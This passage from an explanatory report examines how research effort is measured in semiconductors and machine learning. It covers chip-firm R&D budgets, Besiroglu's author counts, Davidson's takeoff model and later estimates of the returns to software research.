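| TSMC | nearly $3.7bn (2020) | $6.36bn (2024) | 13.5% |
| Samsung, chips only | $5.6bn (2020) | $9.5bn (2024) | 13.2% |
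| Nvidia | about $1.4bn (2014) | $18.5bn (year to January 2026) | about 24% |

The growth rates for TSMC and Samsung are not comparable with the ten-year rates because they cover only 2020 to 2024, which were good years for the whole industry. The 2020 figures for both companies come from IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 4% After Hitting Record in 2020* (2021). All of the growth at Samsung, which is a large memory maker as well as a contract manufacturer, came in 2024. TechInsights reported a 71 per cent rise that year, which puts Samsung's 2023 spending at about $5.6 billion, the same as in 2020.

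Nvidia must have spent at least $1.36 billion on research in 2014, because it was among the ten biggest spenders that year and Texas Instruments just missed the list with that amount. Growth in its research spending has sped up since. Its accounts show that it spent $8.7 billion in the year to January 2024, $12.9 billion the next year and $18.5 billion the year after that. In the three months to April 2026 it spent $6.3 billion, 58 per cent more than a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

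Mergers inflate some of these company rates. After AMD bought the chip designer Xilinx in 2022, AMD's accounts included the cost of Xilinx's engineers, which raised AMD's research spending without any increase in research. The merger did not affect the industry totals, which already included both firms.

### Effective researchers since 2014

We need to divide these figures by a skilled wage to compare them with the growth of 6.8 per cent a year in research effort between 1971 and 2014. The income of American male graduates, the wage that Bloom and colleagues used, rose about 3.3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2015. At that rate, it would have risen from $92,898 in 2015 to about $102,000 in 2018 and $129,000 in 2025. Spending by US chip firms would then have paid for about 378,000 effective researchers in 2018 and 597,000 in 2025, growth of 6.5 per cent a year.

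That is very close to 6.8 per cent, but the match depends on the choice of series and period. The worldwide total grew by 6.1 per cent a year between 2014 and 2024, but the same wage assumption reduces this to 2.8 per cent, less than half the historical rate. Effort was flat or falling until 2020, then grew by 7 to 9 per cent a year. Intel's effort barely changed over the decade.

The slow growth also began before 2014. According to IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D Growth Slows in 2015* (2016), worldwide spending grew 4.0 per cent a year in the previous ten years, or well under 1 per cent a year after adjusting for wage growth. If this is right, growth slowed towards the end of the original study's period, which its average of 6.8 per cent does not show, and the recent growth is partly a recovery.

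Wages are the weakest part of this calculation. Prices and pay rose quickly in the early 2020s, so the assumed wage growth of 3.3 per cent a year is probably too low for that period. If graduate pay rose 5 per cent a year after 2018, research effort at US firms grew by 4.8 per cent a year instead of 6.5. Pay at chip firms may also have risen faster than graduate pay in general. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing* puts the average wage in the American industry at $138,100 in 2015, about 50 per cent more than the graduate income used in the study. Dividing by this higher wage would cut the number of effective researchers for 2015 by a third, but it would change the growth rate only if the ratio between the two wages has since changed.

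An American wage also fits some of the spending better than the rest, because the association counts everything that US companies spend on research, including at their laboratories abroad. A survey by NCSES (2024), the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation, counts research that companies carry out inside the United States. NCSES found $47.4 billion of research in 2021 by the semiconductor manufacturing industry, which in the survey also includes makers of other electronic components. About half of the company-funded part took place in California.

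None of these totals continues the original series. Continuing it would require updating the same companies' accounts and patent shares and deciding which new companies to add. The comparison with 6.8 per cent is therefore rough and more useful for the direction of change than for the exact rate.

### Design firms, software and networking

In 2014 the ten largest semiconductor research budgets belonged to five companies that made their own chips, four that only designed them, and the contract manufacturer TSMC. Intel's share of the world total fell from 21 per cent that year to about 16 per cent in 2024. Among the design firms, Nvidia's share rose from about 2 per cent to 12 per cent and AMD's from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. In its latest financial year Nvidia spent more on research than Intel did in 2024.

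TSMC's research budget in 2024 was about half of Nvidia's, which strengthens the objection that some of the firms in the count do little of the work behind Moore's Law. A total that rises because of Nvidia may therefore be a poor guide to the effort to increase transistor density, although it may be a useful guide to the effort to make faster AI processors. Work on faster AI processors needs a different measure of output, such as computing per dollar.

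Much of Nvidia's research isn't on chips. The company describes products that include central processors, systems that join 72 of its graphics processors into a single machine, software for running AI models, and a family of open AI models called Nemotron. It also sells networking equipment, a business it enlarged by buying Mellanox in 2020. Nvidia reports a single research figure for all of this. Some of the money pays for training AI models, so a forecaster who adds chip research to AI research will count that money twice.

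Sales give a rough idea of how much of Nvidia's business is chips. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the year to January 2026. The market research firm Gartner (2026), in a table reprinted by DIGIT, counts only semiconductor revenue and gives Nvidia $125.7 billion for 2025. That is 58 per cent of the company's reported revenue, compared with 59 per cent a year earlier. If research followed the same split, Nvidia would have spent about $10.8 billion on chip research in the latest year instead of $18.5 billion, and that spending would still have grown by over 40 per cent.

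The adjustment makes more difference over a longer period. If all of Nvidia's research in 2014 was on chips, its chip research grew by about 19 per cent a year to the latest year, rather than 24 per cent. The adjustment is crude because research need not follow sales. For example, Gartner may leave out the value of memory chips that Nvidia buys from other firms and resells in its products, and Nvidia does little of the research behind those chips. Bloom and colleagues used patents to make a similar correction for IBM and Samsung, and a modern version of their series would need one for Nvidia.

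Ratios of research spending to revenue can mislead when the two figures cover different parts of a company. Slashdot's *Intel Outspends Rivals In R&D* (2025) repeats a comparison in which Samsung spent 4 per cent of its revenue on research and Intel 31 per cent. The Samsung figure seems to be its chip research divided by the revenue of the whole company, which also sells phones and televisions. Gartner puts Samsung's chip revenue in 2024 at $65.7 billion, and its $9.5 billion of chip research is about 14 per cent of that.

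### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Some of the largest buyers of chips now design their own. Google has used its own AI processors, called tensor processing units, since the mid-2010s, and Amazon and Microsoft have since developed processors for their data centres. These companies don't report the cost of this work separately from their other research, most of which goes into software. Apple began designing chips for its phones even earlier. The Congressional Research Service listed it among the 20 largest semiconductor firms by revenue in 2015, although Apple sells its chips only inside its own products.

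Totals for semiconductor companies leave out cloud companies' own chip research, and they probably leave out more of it now than in 2014, so the measured growth rate is probably too low. If cloud companies spent nothing on chip design in 2014 and $10 billion in 2024, worldwide spending on chip research grew 7.0 per cent a year rather than 6.1 per cent. If they spent $20 billion in 2024, it grew 7.9 per cent a year. Their actual spending may be well below $10 billion. Cloud companies also pay specialist firms such as Broadcom to do part of the design work, and the totals already include those firms' research spending.

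### Nvidia, all chip firms, and their suppliers

The measured growth rate depends far more on which companies are included than on which deflator is used. Nvidia's research spending grew about 24 per cent a year, while the whole industry's grew 6.1 per cent. Without Nvidia, the worldwide total rose from about $55 billion to $90 billion between 2014 and 2024, or 5.0 per cent a year. Wages grew 3.3 per cent a year, so research effort outside Nvidia grew less than 2 per cent a year.

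The latest American figures depend even more on Nvidia. US chip firms spent $6.8 billion more on research in 2025 than in 2024, and Nvidia's own spending rose by $5.6 billion over nearly the same period. If the association counts all of Nvidia's research spending, the other US firms raised theirs by only about 2 per cent, which is probably less than wages rose. The exact figure is uncertain because Nvidia's financial year ends in January and the association may have revised its 2024 total. But research spending in most of the industry clearly grew much more slowly than Nvidia's.

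Equipment suppliers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and ASML, whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. Bloom and colleagues counted such firms, but the McClean Report covers semiconductor companies, and the American survey treats chip equipment makers as a separate industry.

Adding the suppliers would probably raise the growth rate only slightly, because their budgets are small compared with those of the chip firms. If they had spent $8 billion in 2014, a seventh of what chip firms spent, and increased it by 10 per cent a year, the combined total would have grown 6.7 per cent a year instead of 6.1. For the combined total to grow 10 per cent a year, the suppliers would have had to spend about $71 billion in 2024, more than four times Intel's budget.

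## Besiroglu's estimates of research effort in machine learning

Chip companies publish their research budgets, but no comparable figures exist for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. In the 2010s universities did much of the work, and the technology companies that did the rest seldom reported it separately from their other research. Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, instead estimated research effort from the number of people publishing scientific papers. Besiroglu's master's dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared this estimate with progress on standard tests.

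The dissertation covers computer vision (images), natural language processing (text) and machine learning on graphs (networks, such as the bonds in a molecule). Research effort rose steeply in all three subfields, but progress did not speed up. Davidson (2023) used one of the dissertation's figures in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* to forecast how fast AI could advance.

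### Benchmark records as the measure of progress

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems, such as a set of labelled photographs that a program must classify. Besiroglu's output data are the best results achieved over time on 93 benchmarks. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy counts 56 measures of progress for computer vision, which leaves 37 for language and graphs.

Benchmark records move in jumps. One may stand for a year until a new model beats it by several points, so the growth rate on any single benchmark depends heavily on the start and end dates. Using 93 benchmarks averages out some of this noise, but they are not independent, because one good new design can break many records in the same year.

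### From author counts to research input

Besiroglu built the input series in four steps:

1. Find the papers published in each subfield, using Web of Science (an index of journals) and arXiv (a site where researchers post papers before formal publication).
2. Count the distinct authors, so that someone with five papers counts once.
3. Estimate how many authors worked in each country, and multiply that number by the average salary of a scientist there.
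4. Add up the countries.

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a wage. Besiroglu instead multiplies the number of researchers by a wage, which gives an estimated wage bill that excludes all non-labour research spending.

If salaries also go up by 4 per cent while the number of authors stays the same, Besiroglu's input goes up by 4 per cent but the number of effective researchers does not change. *Takeoff speeds report*, the detailed document behind Davidson's paper, corrects the series for inflation, so only salary growth above inflation still affects it. That growth is small compared with the growth in the number of authors.

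Weighting researchers by salary can make measured input grow more slowly than headcount. Suppose a subfield has 80 authors in a country where scientists earn $100,000 and 20 in a country where they earn $40,000, for a total of $8.8 million. If each country later has 200 authors, headcount has grown fourfold but input only 3.2-fold, to $28 million. Weighting by salary treats better-paid scientists as doing more research, which is doubtful across countries. Salaries depend largely on how rich a country is, so a researcher who moved from Beijing to California would count for more even if their work stayed the same.

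### Growth of input, 2012 to 2020

The growth rates below are the inflation-adjusted ones in Davidson's report, and they are logarithmic. The last two columns are calculated from them. The final column assumes that progress kept a steady pace and that λ, the exponent on research effort, is 1.

| Subfield | Input growth a year | Rise over eight years | Research productivity in 2020, relative to 2012 |
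|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 20% | 5-fold | one-fifth |
| Natural language processing | 36% | 18-fold | one-eighteenth |
| Machine learning on graphs | 42% | 29-fold | one twenty-ninth |

The assumption of steady progress simplifies Clancy's summary that rising research effort produced no visible increase in the rate of improvement in any of the three subfields. On these figures, research productivity in machine learning fell three to six times as fast as in semiconductors, where Bloom and colleagues found a decline of 6.8 per cent a year.

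The estimates are much less certain than the table suggests. Clancy says vision research rose by an order of magnitude, but the table shows a fivefold rise. Inflation of 2 per cent a year would explain only a small part of that gap, so Clancy's figure probably covers a longer period. Davidson thinks the true growth rates were lower than estimated, mostly because the estimates seem very high.

Differences between subfields should also be interpreted with care. Machine learning on graphs was small in 2012, so its growth rate is sensitive to researchers moving in from other subfields. A vision researcher who switches to graphs adds to the graph total but not to the total for machine learning as a whole.

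### Diminishing returns and duplicated effort

Besiroglu estimated research productivity with a statistical model. Taking logarithms of the Jones law of motion shows what such a model has to work out:

$$\ln g_A = \ln\theta - \beta \ln A + \lambda \ln I$$

Here *g_A* is the growth rate of *A*. Fitting means finding the values of β and λ that best match the recorded progress, given the input series.

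If input rises fivefold and progress stays steady, problems may be getting harder (β above zero), or researchers may be duplicating each other's work (λ well below 1), an effect economists call "stepping on toes." In machine learning, this duplication could happen when several teams race to publish the same improvement.

If a technology improves by 40 per cent a year while input grows by 20 per cent, steady growth requires β = 0.5 when λ = 1 and β = 0.25 when λ = 0.5. Both pairs fit the trend exactly and give returns to research of 2, but they imply different responses to a sudden change in effort. If a subfield quadrupled its staff, progress would at first be four times as fast with λ = 1 and twice as fast with λ = 0.5.

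Separating the two explanations therefore requires an input series with sharp changes, and an author count that rose steadily over eight years has few. Erdil and colleagues had the same difficulty with 67 years of American productivity data. The machine learning evidence shows that at least one of the two effects was strong, but it is a poor guide to how much each contributed.

This matters less for long-run forecasts than it might seem. Davidson assumes λ = 1 and points out that a lower value would require a correspondingly higher estimate of 1/β, because past data determine only the product of the two, the returns to research. But a strong duplication effect does lengthen the delay before faster growth in effort fully speeds up progress.

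### Benchmark ceilings

Accuracy, measured as the percentage of correct answers, can't go above 100. If steady effort halved a system's error rate every two years, its accuracy could rise from 50 per cent to 75, then 87.5, then 93.75. The gain would shrink from 25 points to about 6 even though the error rate kept halving. A model fitted to the accuracy scores would show research getting much harder, but some of that apparent difficulty would come only from the scale.

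Many benchmarks saturate quickly, according to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). It cites the 2021 edition of Stanford's AI Index, which noted that gains on vision benchmarks were flattening while language systems were outpacing the available tests. Using error rates doesn't fully solve the problem, because even a perfect system would score below 100 per cent on a test with some wrong answers in its key.

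Researchers tend to leave a benchmark once its scores are near the maximum. They remain in the input series, which covers everyone who publishes in the subfield. If vision research grew fivefold while the number of problems it worked on doubled, effort per problem rose only 2.5-fold, or about 11 per cent a year instead of 20. Defenders of the older growth models made a similar argument about the whole economy.

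Both effects bias the dissertation towards finding a fall in research productivity, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole fall. For productivity in computer vision to have stayed level, true progress would have had to be five times as fast in 2020 as in 2012, or 2.5 times as fast after allowing for the spread of research effort over more problems.

### Errors in counting people

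Some research never appears in papers. Britz, in *Replication Issues in AI research*, estimated around 2020 that deep learning submissions had increased about fivefold over the previous few years, while the number of people working on something related to AI had probably gone up 10 to 25 times. The second figure was a guess, and it includes engineers who use existing methods but do no research. Still, if unpublished work was a growing share of the total, author counts understate the growth of research effort. If the share of vision researchers who do not publish rose from 20 per cent in 2012 to 50 per cent in 2020, a fivefold rise in published authors would mean an eightfold rise in researchers, or 26 per cent a year.

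Newcomers create an error in the opposite direction, because counting them equally overstates the growth in effort. Davidson finds the salary adjustment unconvincing because, within any one country, it gives a new doctoral student the same weight as an experienced scientist, and the new researchers are mostly young. If the number of authors rose fivefold and each newcomer did half as much useful research as an established author, effort rose only threefold, or about 14 per cent a year.

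Counting distinct authors also differs from counting full-time researchers. Someone who contributes one figure to one vision paper counts as much as someone who works on vision all year, and a person who publishes on both images and text counts in both subfields.

Changes in how researchers share credit can also distort the trend. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) found that the average team behind academic AI papers grew between 1983 and 2023, most steeply among prominent papers on arXiv. Because Besiroglu counted each author once, larger teams don't automatically raise the count, but they can raise it without any extra research being done. Suppose 1,000 researchers each write one paper alone every two years, so that 500 of them appear in the data each year. If each then adds a colleague's name to the paper, as many as 1,000 could appear each year.

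Part of the growth in team size may reflect a real increase in effort, since harder problems can need more people. Harrison interprets the trend as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Changing customs about who deserves credit would produce the same trend, and the two explanations can't be told apart using the publication data.

### Computing as a missing input

Benchmark records improved during the 2010s partly because researchers trained larger models on more powerful machines. Besiroglu's input series counts only people, so gains from extra computing are attributed to the researchers. If computing grew faster than the number of authors, including it in the input would have made the measured fall in productivity steeper.

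*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a formula from the standard economics of production to separate capital from labour. Output depends on capital, which for AI includes the machines that process information, and on labour, the people working in occupations relevant to AI research. The exponents on capital and labour are α and 1 − α, so the combined input grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates. If computing for vision research grew by 70 per cent a year and the number of authors by 20 per cent, and each had a weight of one-half, total input grew by 45 per cent a year.

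Author counts don't measure how much computing a paper used. They could still have been a fair proxy for all research effort if computing per researcher had stayed about the same, but that assumption became less and less accurate. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic-only teams had become less common in compute-intensive research, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

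### Davidson's use of the estimates

Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson expresses the effective size of a training run as the product of the money spent on computing, the computing each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Besiroglu's figures affect only the estimate of algorithmic efficiency, while the hardware estimate relies on the semiconductor research data of Bloom and colleagues.

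The calculation for algorithms goes as follows:

1. Research input grew by 20 per cent a year, which is Besiroglu's figure for computer vision.
2. The computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. This comes from OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* and is a growth rate of 52 per cent a year.
3. Dividing 52 by 20 gives returns to research of about 2.5. Each doubling of cumulative effort therefore doubled the efficiency of algorithms about 2.5 times.
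4. Davidson halves this to 1.25. Progress on image classification was probably unusually fast because researchers could test ideas quickly, and the areas where people measure progress may be the ones where it is fastest.
5. Once governments and companies realise how valuable advanced AI could be, research input grows by 25 per cent a year. Multiplying by 1.25 gives algorithms that improve by 31 per cent a year.

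Davidson chose 25 per cent partly because Besiroglu's estimates run from 20 to 42 per cent, and stayed near the lower end for consistency with step 1. Davidson guessed the level of spending separately, scaling up the $1 billion or so spent by the laboratory DeepMind to roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year for AI software research worldwide.

The calculation uses Besiroglu's input series but not the benchmark records or the fitted research productivity. Errors in counting authors affect it, but the ceiling problem doesn't, because AlexNet's score stays fixed and only the computing needed to reach it changes. The calculation also combines an efficiency figure for one image-classification task with an author count for all of computer vision.

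Davidson adds another reason for caution. The law of motion links progress to cumulative effort, but Besiroglu's figures are for yearly effort. Suppose vision research had grown by 10 per cent a year for a long time before 2012 and by 20 per cent a year afterwards. Cumulative effort would then have grown by only about 14 per cent a year between 2012 and 2020, and the returns would be higher than 2.5.

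### How much the growth rate matters

As long as humans do the research, errors in the estimate of research input largely cancel out. Suppose research effort in vision had really grown by 40 per cent a year. The same method would give half the returns, about 0.65, but anchoring the forecast in the same way would double the forecast growth in effort, to about 50 per cent. The product of the two would still be a little over 30 per cent a year.

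They do not cancel once AI systems do the research themselves. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, and whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns. Davidson illustrates this with 1,000 AI systems that take a year to double the cumulative research effort. The next doubling needs twice as much work. With returns of 1.25, the same chips can then run about 2,400 systems, and the next doubling takes around ten months. With returns of 0.7, they can run only about 1,600, and it takes about fifteen months.

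If the return is above 1, progress gets faster and faster even with a fixed stock of chips, at least until returns decline. Davidson calls this a software singularity. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold for a world in which AI does all the research.

The table applies Davidson's method, including the halving, to the input growth rates calculated above. All rows except the top two use invented error sizes, so they show only how sensitive the result is to such errors.

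| What counts as research input | Growth a year | Returns | Returns after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision authors, as Besiroglu estimated | 20% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Language-processing authors | 36% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Vision, newcomers half as productive | 14% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Vision, with slower growth before 2012 | 14% | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Vision, with growing unpublished work | 26% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Vision, with computing as half of input | 45% | 1.2 | 0.6 |

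The second row combines the input growth of one subfield with the output growth of another, so it is not a fair estimate for either. Davidson notes that algorithms may have improved faster in subfields whose research effort grew faster. Even so, plausible changes to the count can put the returns above or below 1. Davidson allowed for much of this uncertainty by letting the returns vary between 0.8 and 5 in the model's random simulations. With a central value of 2.5 instead of 1.25, AI that can do all cognitive tasks would arrive about three years earlier.

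### What has replaced the 2020 figures

Later work has mostly replaced the dissertation's measure of output. Papers that Besiroglu co-wrote in 2022 and 2024 estimated how much less computing newer algorithms need to reach a given level of performance, first in vision and then in language. Unlike raw benchmark records, this measure separates gains due to better algorithms from gains due to bigger machines.

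The returns are still uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews estimates based on the Jones model for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. The estimates give a substantial probability that returns are above 1, but their ranges also include values below 1.

Researchers still don't agree on how to count inputs. The same post argues that paper counts miss ideas that pass from one field to another or from universities to companies, while counts of the staff and computing inside AI companies leave out research done elsewhere. University research effort probably grows more slowly than company effort, so adding it to a company count would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise the estimated returns.

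Besiroglu's series is still a useful record of published research between 2012 and 2020. Extending its growth rates into the 2020s would be a mistake, because companies now do more of the research that needs large amounts of computing, and a count of authors leaves out their unpublished work and their chips.

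## Counting researchers by papers, occupations and code contributions

Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation gave every published author in a country the same weight and left out computing. Three later papers instead measure research effort using the publication records of the people behind each AI model, census records of occupations, and the number of tests that the developers of a chess program ran. Each paper also estimates how much progress depends on research effort, and the estimates vary a good deal with the measure used.

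### Scoring teams by their publication records

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) studied two standard computer vision tests. In ImageNet a program names the object in a photograph, and in MS COCO it finds the objects in a larger scene. The researchers collected 151 models published between 2012 and 2021, with each model's performance and the computing used to train it.

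They also estimated the human capital behind each model, meaning the total research ability of its team, by training a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers from arXiv. The network took in facts about a paper's authors, such as their earlier publications and citations, their departments' grants and their institutions' rank, and predicted how often other researchers would cite the paper and how prestigious a journal or conference would publish it. Halfway through, the network compressed those facts into a single number. The predictions depended on that number, so training made it a summary of the team's quality.

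On 4,081 papers held back from training, the score explained more than 55 per cent of the variation in citations and journal quality, four to five times as much as the usual measures, such as the number of earlier papers. It also worked for researchers with two or fewer earlier papers, for whom the usual measures are almost uninformative, so it is an improvement for a field that grew mainly by adding newcomers.

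The score partly measures prestige, because people cite papers from famous institutions more often regardless of quality. It also has no natural unit, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. The last stage of the network can multiply the score by any number and add any constant, so training does little to determine where zero lies. If two teams score 1 and 2, the second appears twice as able as the first. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions just as good, but the second team would then appear only 9 per cent more able. For the same reason, the score is a poor guide to how fast research labour grew.

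### The weights on labour and computing

Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones law of motion with two inputs. With β defined as before, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = B\,A^{-\beta} S^{\gamma} C^{\kappa}$$

where *S* is the team's human capital, *C* is the computing it used for training, and *B* is a constant. The exponents γ (gamma) and κ (kappa) give the percentage increase in the rate of progress from one per cent more of each input.

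They measured progress as a model's improvement over the baselines that researchers were using at the time. Their scale adds the natural logarithm of the factor by which accuracy rose to that of the factor by which errors fell. A rise from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy counts as 0.81, and a rise from 90 to 95 per cent counts as 0.75, although it is half as many percentage points. This removes much of the distortion that the 100 per cent ceiling causes in raw benchmark scores.

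The comparison is between papers from the same year, which could all draw on roughly the same stock of ideas. This avoids the usual problem with time series, where effort and technology rise together and their effects can't be separated. However, comparing teams doesn't reveal duplicated work. If ten teams chase the same record, each may beat the baseline by a good margin, while the field gains little more than it would have from one team.

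Estimates from 136 models across both tests put the exponent on computing, κ, at 0.145 to 0.176 and the exponent on human capital, γ, at 0.278 to 0.298. Doubling a team's computing would therefore speed up progress by 11 to 13 per cent, and doubling its human capital would speed it up by 21 to 23 per cent. In a competitive market, a laboratory that spends its money well divides it in proportion to the exponents, so 34 to 37 per cent would go to computing. The estimates for the separate tests range from 29 per cent for image classification to 44 per cent for object detection. By comparison, American universities spend 3 to 20 per cent of their research money on equipment in most scientific and engineering fields.

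These shares are what a laboratory should spend according to the model, and may differ from what laboratories actually spent. The problem with the human capital score affects them too. Adding a constant to every score would shrink the proportional gaps between teams, so the fitted γ would have to be larger to explain the same differences in performance, and computing's share would fall.

The computing data are also incomplete, because they cover only the final training run and teams usually make many smaller trial runs first. If some teams make far more trial runs than others, the resulting error pushes κ towards zero, and the true share of computing is higher than estimated. On the other hand, the data include only papers that described their training in enough detail, and those teams may have used their computing unusually well. The estimates held up when Besiroglu and colleagues dropped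 a few models at random or grouped the papers into periods of 6 or 18 months.

### A 1.7- to 2-fold rise in productivity growth

If research depends more on equipment, economic growth pays for more equipment, which speeds up research and raises growth again. The number of scientists doesn't respond in the same way. Besiroglu and colleagues put this loop into a growth model, in which the long-run growth rate of productivity is

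$$g = \frac{\gamma + \kappa}{\beta - \kappa}\, n$$

where *n* is the growth rate of the labour force. A larger κ raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom, so growth rises steeply with it.

For this step, the only figure they took from the vision data was computing's share of spending. They set γ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, in line with earlier studies of research in general. A computing share of 34 per cent implies a κ of about 0.21. With *n* at 1 per cent, which reproduces their published figures, productivity grows by 0.61/0.29, or 2.1 per cent a year. A share of 37 per cent gives 2.4 per cent. American productivity grew 1.2 per cent a year between 1948 and 2021, so they predict growth 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

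The result depends heavily on β. With the same 34 per cent share, a β of 0.4 would give growth of 3.2 per cent and 0.6 would give 1.6 per cent. Estimates of β in the studies that Besiroglu and colleagues reviewed range from −0.44 to 0.98.

The prediction also assumes that all American research comes to rely on computing as much as computer vision did. Computer vision had millions of labelled images to learn from, and extra computing may help less in fields where data are scarce. Besiroglu and colleagues reply that people will pay to produce the data wherever the research is valuable enough. Even if they are right, the model gives a long-run rate, and adoption could take decades. For measuring inputs, the estimate that computing should get about a third of the weight is more useful than the growth forecast because it doesn't depend on these assumptions.

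### Occupations in the census

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Michael Douglas and Sergiy Verstyuk give computing a weight of 0.2 and labour a weight of 0.8. For labour, they count the Americans whose recorded occupation is "computer systems analysts and computer scientists", using figures for 1970 to 2022 from IPUMS, a database of census records. They graph the series without stating a growth rate, but they say that the occupation grew faster than total employment and that its growth slowed substantially after 2000.

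An occupational count includes people who never publish, and it goes back much further than most counts of AI authors. But it also includes systems analysts, most of whom do not work on AI. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that their count is too broad and note that this does not matter if it stays proportional to the true number.

That assumption is doubtful for recent years. If the occupation grew by 3 per cent a year for a decade while the share of its members working on AI rose from 2 to 10 per cent, the number of people working on AI would grow by 19 per cent a year. Douglas and Verstyuk raise the same doubt about their computing series, which covers all American investment in computers. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3 per cent of that investment in 2010 and 18 per cent in 2022.

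They don't correct for ability. They defend this by arguing that the occupation's pay premium over the average has been constant since 1970, which suggests that its workers haven't become much more or less skilled relative to everyone else.

The weight of 0.8 on labour is the share of value added that the American scientific research and development industry paid to its employees in 2017, according to national accounts. It is probably too high for AI research today, because that industry covers many sciences and 2017 came before the largest spending on AI computing.

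### Whether labour explains the trend

Douglas and Verstyuk compare their combined input with six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, accuracy on ImageNet, a language benchmark, the ratings of chess programs, and an index they built from 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing doubled about every two. The model is meant to explain this five-to-one ratio.

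Computing that doubles every two years, with a weight of 0.2, doubles output every ten years even if labour doesn't grow. If labour had also grown by 3 per cent a year, the model would predict a doubling about every seven and a half years. The model overpredicts papers and patents in the last decade.

Benchmark results improved much faster, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that computing for AI grew faster than computing in general, citing an estimate that the computing behind leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. With a weight of 0.2 on computing, that implies output doubling every 2.5 years, which again leaves no growth to attribute to labour.

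They conclude that labour is the underappreciated input and that the need for skilled researchers will grow as Moore's Law slows. This may be right, but the conclusion rests on the weight they took from payrolls and not on their output data, because the computing series alone accounts for most of the trends they set out to explain.

### Tests of a chess program

Erdil and colleagues estimated returns of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish, and used the data to estimate how much effort matters. Their input series is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes, averaged over the previous 30 days. A test needs both someone's idea for a change and the computing to try it, so the series mixes labour with experimental computing.

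They measured output by converting chess ratings into software efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new version needs to play as well as an old one. The 255 readings show a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions.

The best fit had a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476. At that λ, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31 per cent. The returns of 0.825 have a standard error of 0.15, so they are well above zero but not reliably below 1, the threshold for a software singularity.

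These exponents also show that dividing the growth rates, 55 by 23, gave 2.4 because Stockfish was temporarily improving faster than it could in steady growth. Its steady rate would be 0.825 times the 23 per cent growth in testing, or 19 per cent a year, but it was improving at 55 per cent. If testing kept growing at the same pace, the fitted law implies that its improvement would slow to about 26 per cent a year after ten years and then gradually approach 19 per cent.

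The error is worst when λ is small. In the Jones law, growth returns to its steady rate at a speed that depends on λ multiplied by the growth of effort, which for Stockfish is only about 9 per cent a year. Erdil and colleagues show that the division becomes exact as λ gets very large, provided that effort is always rising. The division can also underestimate returns when a field is improving more slowly than its steady rate.

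### Author counts in four other fields

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of improvement over a whole period. Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning is how little practice a system needs to reach a given score. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

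The input in each field is the number of distinct authors in OpenAlex, an online index of research papers. In the table, the growth in authors is calculated from the other published figures, and "simple ratio" means output growth divided by input growth.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors a year | Simple ratio | Median returns | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
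| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.437 | 0.821 to 2.420 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.583 | 0.459 to 3.673 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.542 | 1.279 to 6.897 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.077 | 0.245 to 3.095 |

A single observation can't determine three parameters, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Their starting range for the returns was 0.027 to 37.5. One observation narrowed it greatly, but three of the four final intervals still include values above and below 1. For reinforcement learning, the data are compatible both with research that quickly runs into diminishing returns and with research that could accelerate by itself.

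The medians lie close to the simple ratios, but this is limited support for the simple method because the agreement was partly built in. Erdil and colleagues chose starting assumptions that made steady exponential growth the typical outcome, and the simple ratio is correct under steady growth. They warn that the results are sensitive to these assumptions and that there is too little data to tell whether the model itself is right.

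The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the author counts. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only researchers with papers that OpenAlex tags with both computer vision and deep learning. The number of these researchers grew 64 per cent a year, or nearly 600-fold in ten years, presumably because few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012. Besiroglu's 2020 estimate for all of computer vision was 20 per cent a year. Using that figure, the simple ratio would be 4.6 instead of 1.45, well outside the interval in the table.

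### When a flat assumption fits as well

Erdil and colleagues argue that a useful input series should at least beat the assumption that λ is zero, but they report that the available series do not often do so by a significant margin.

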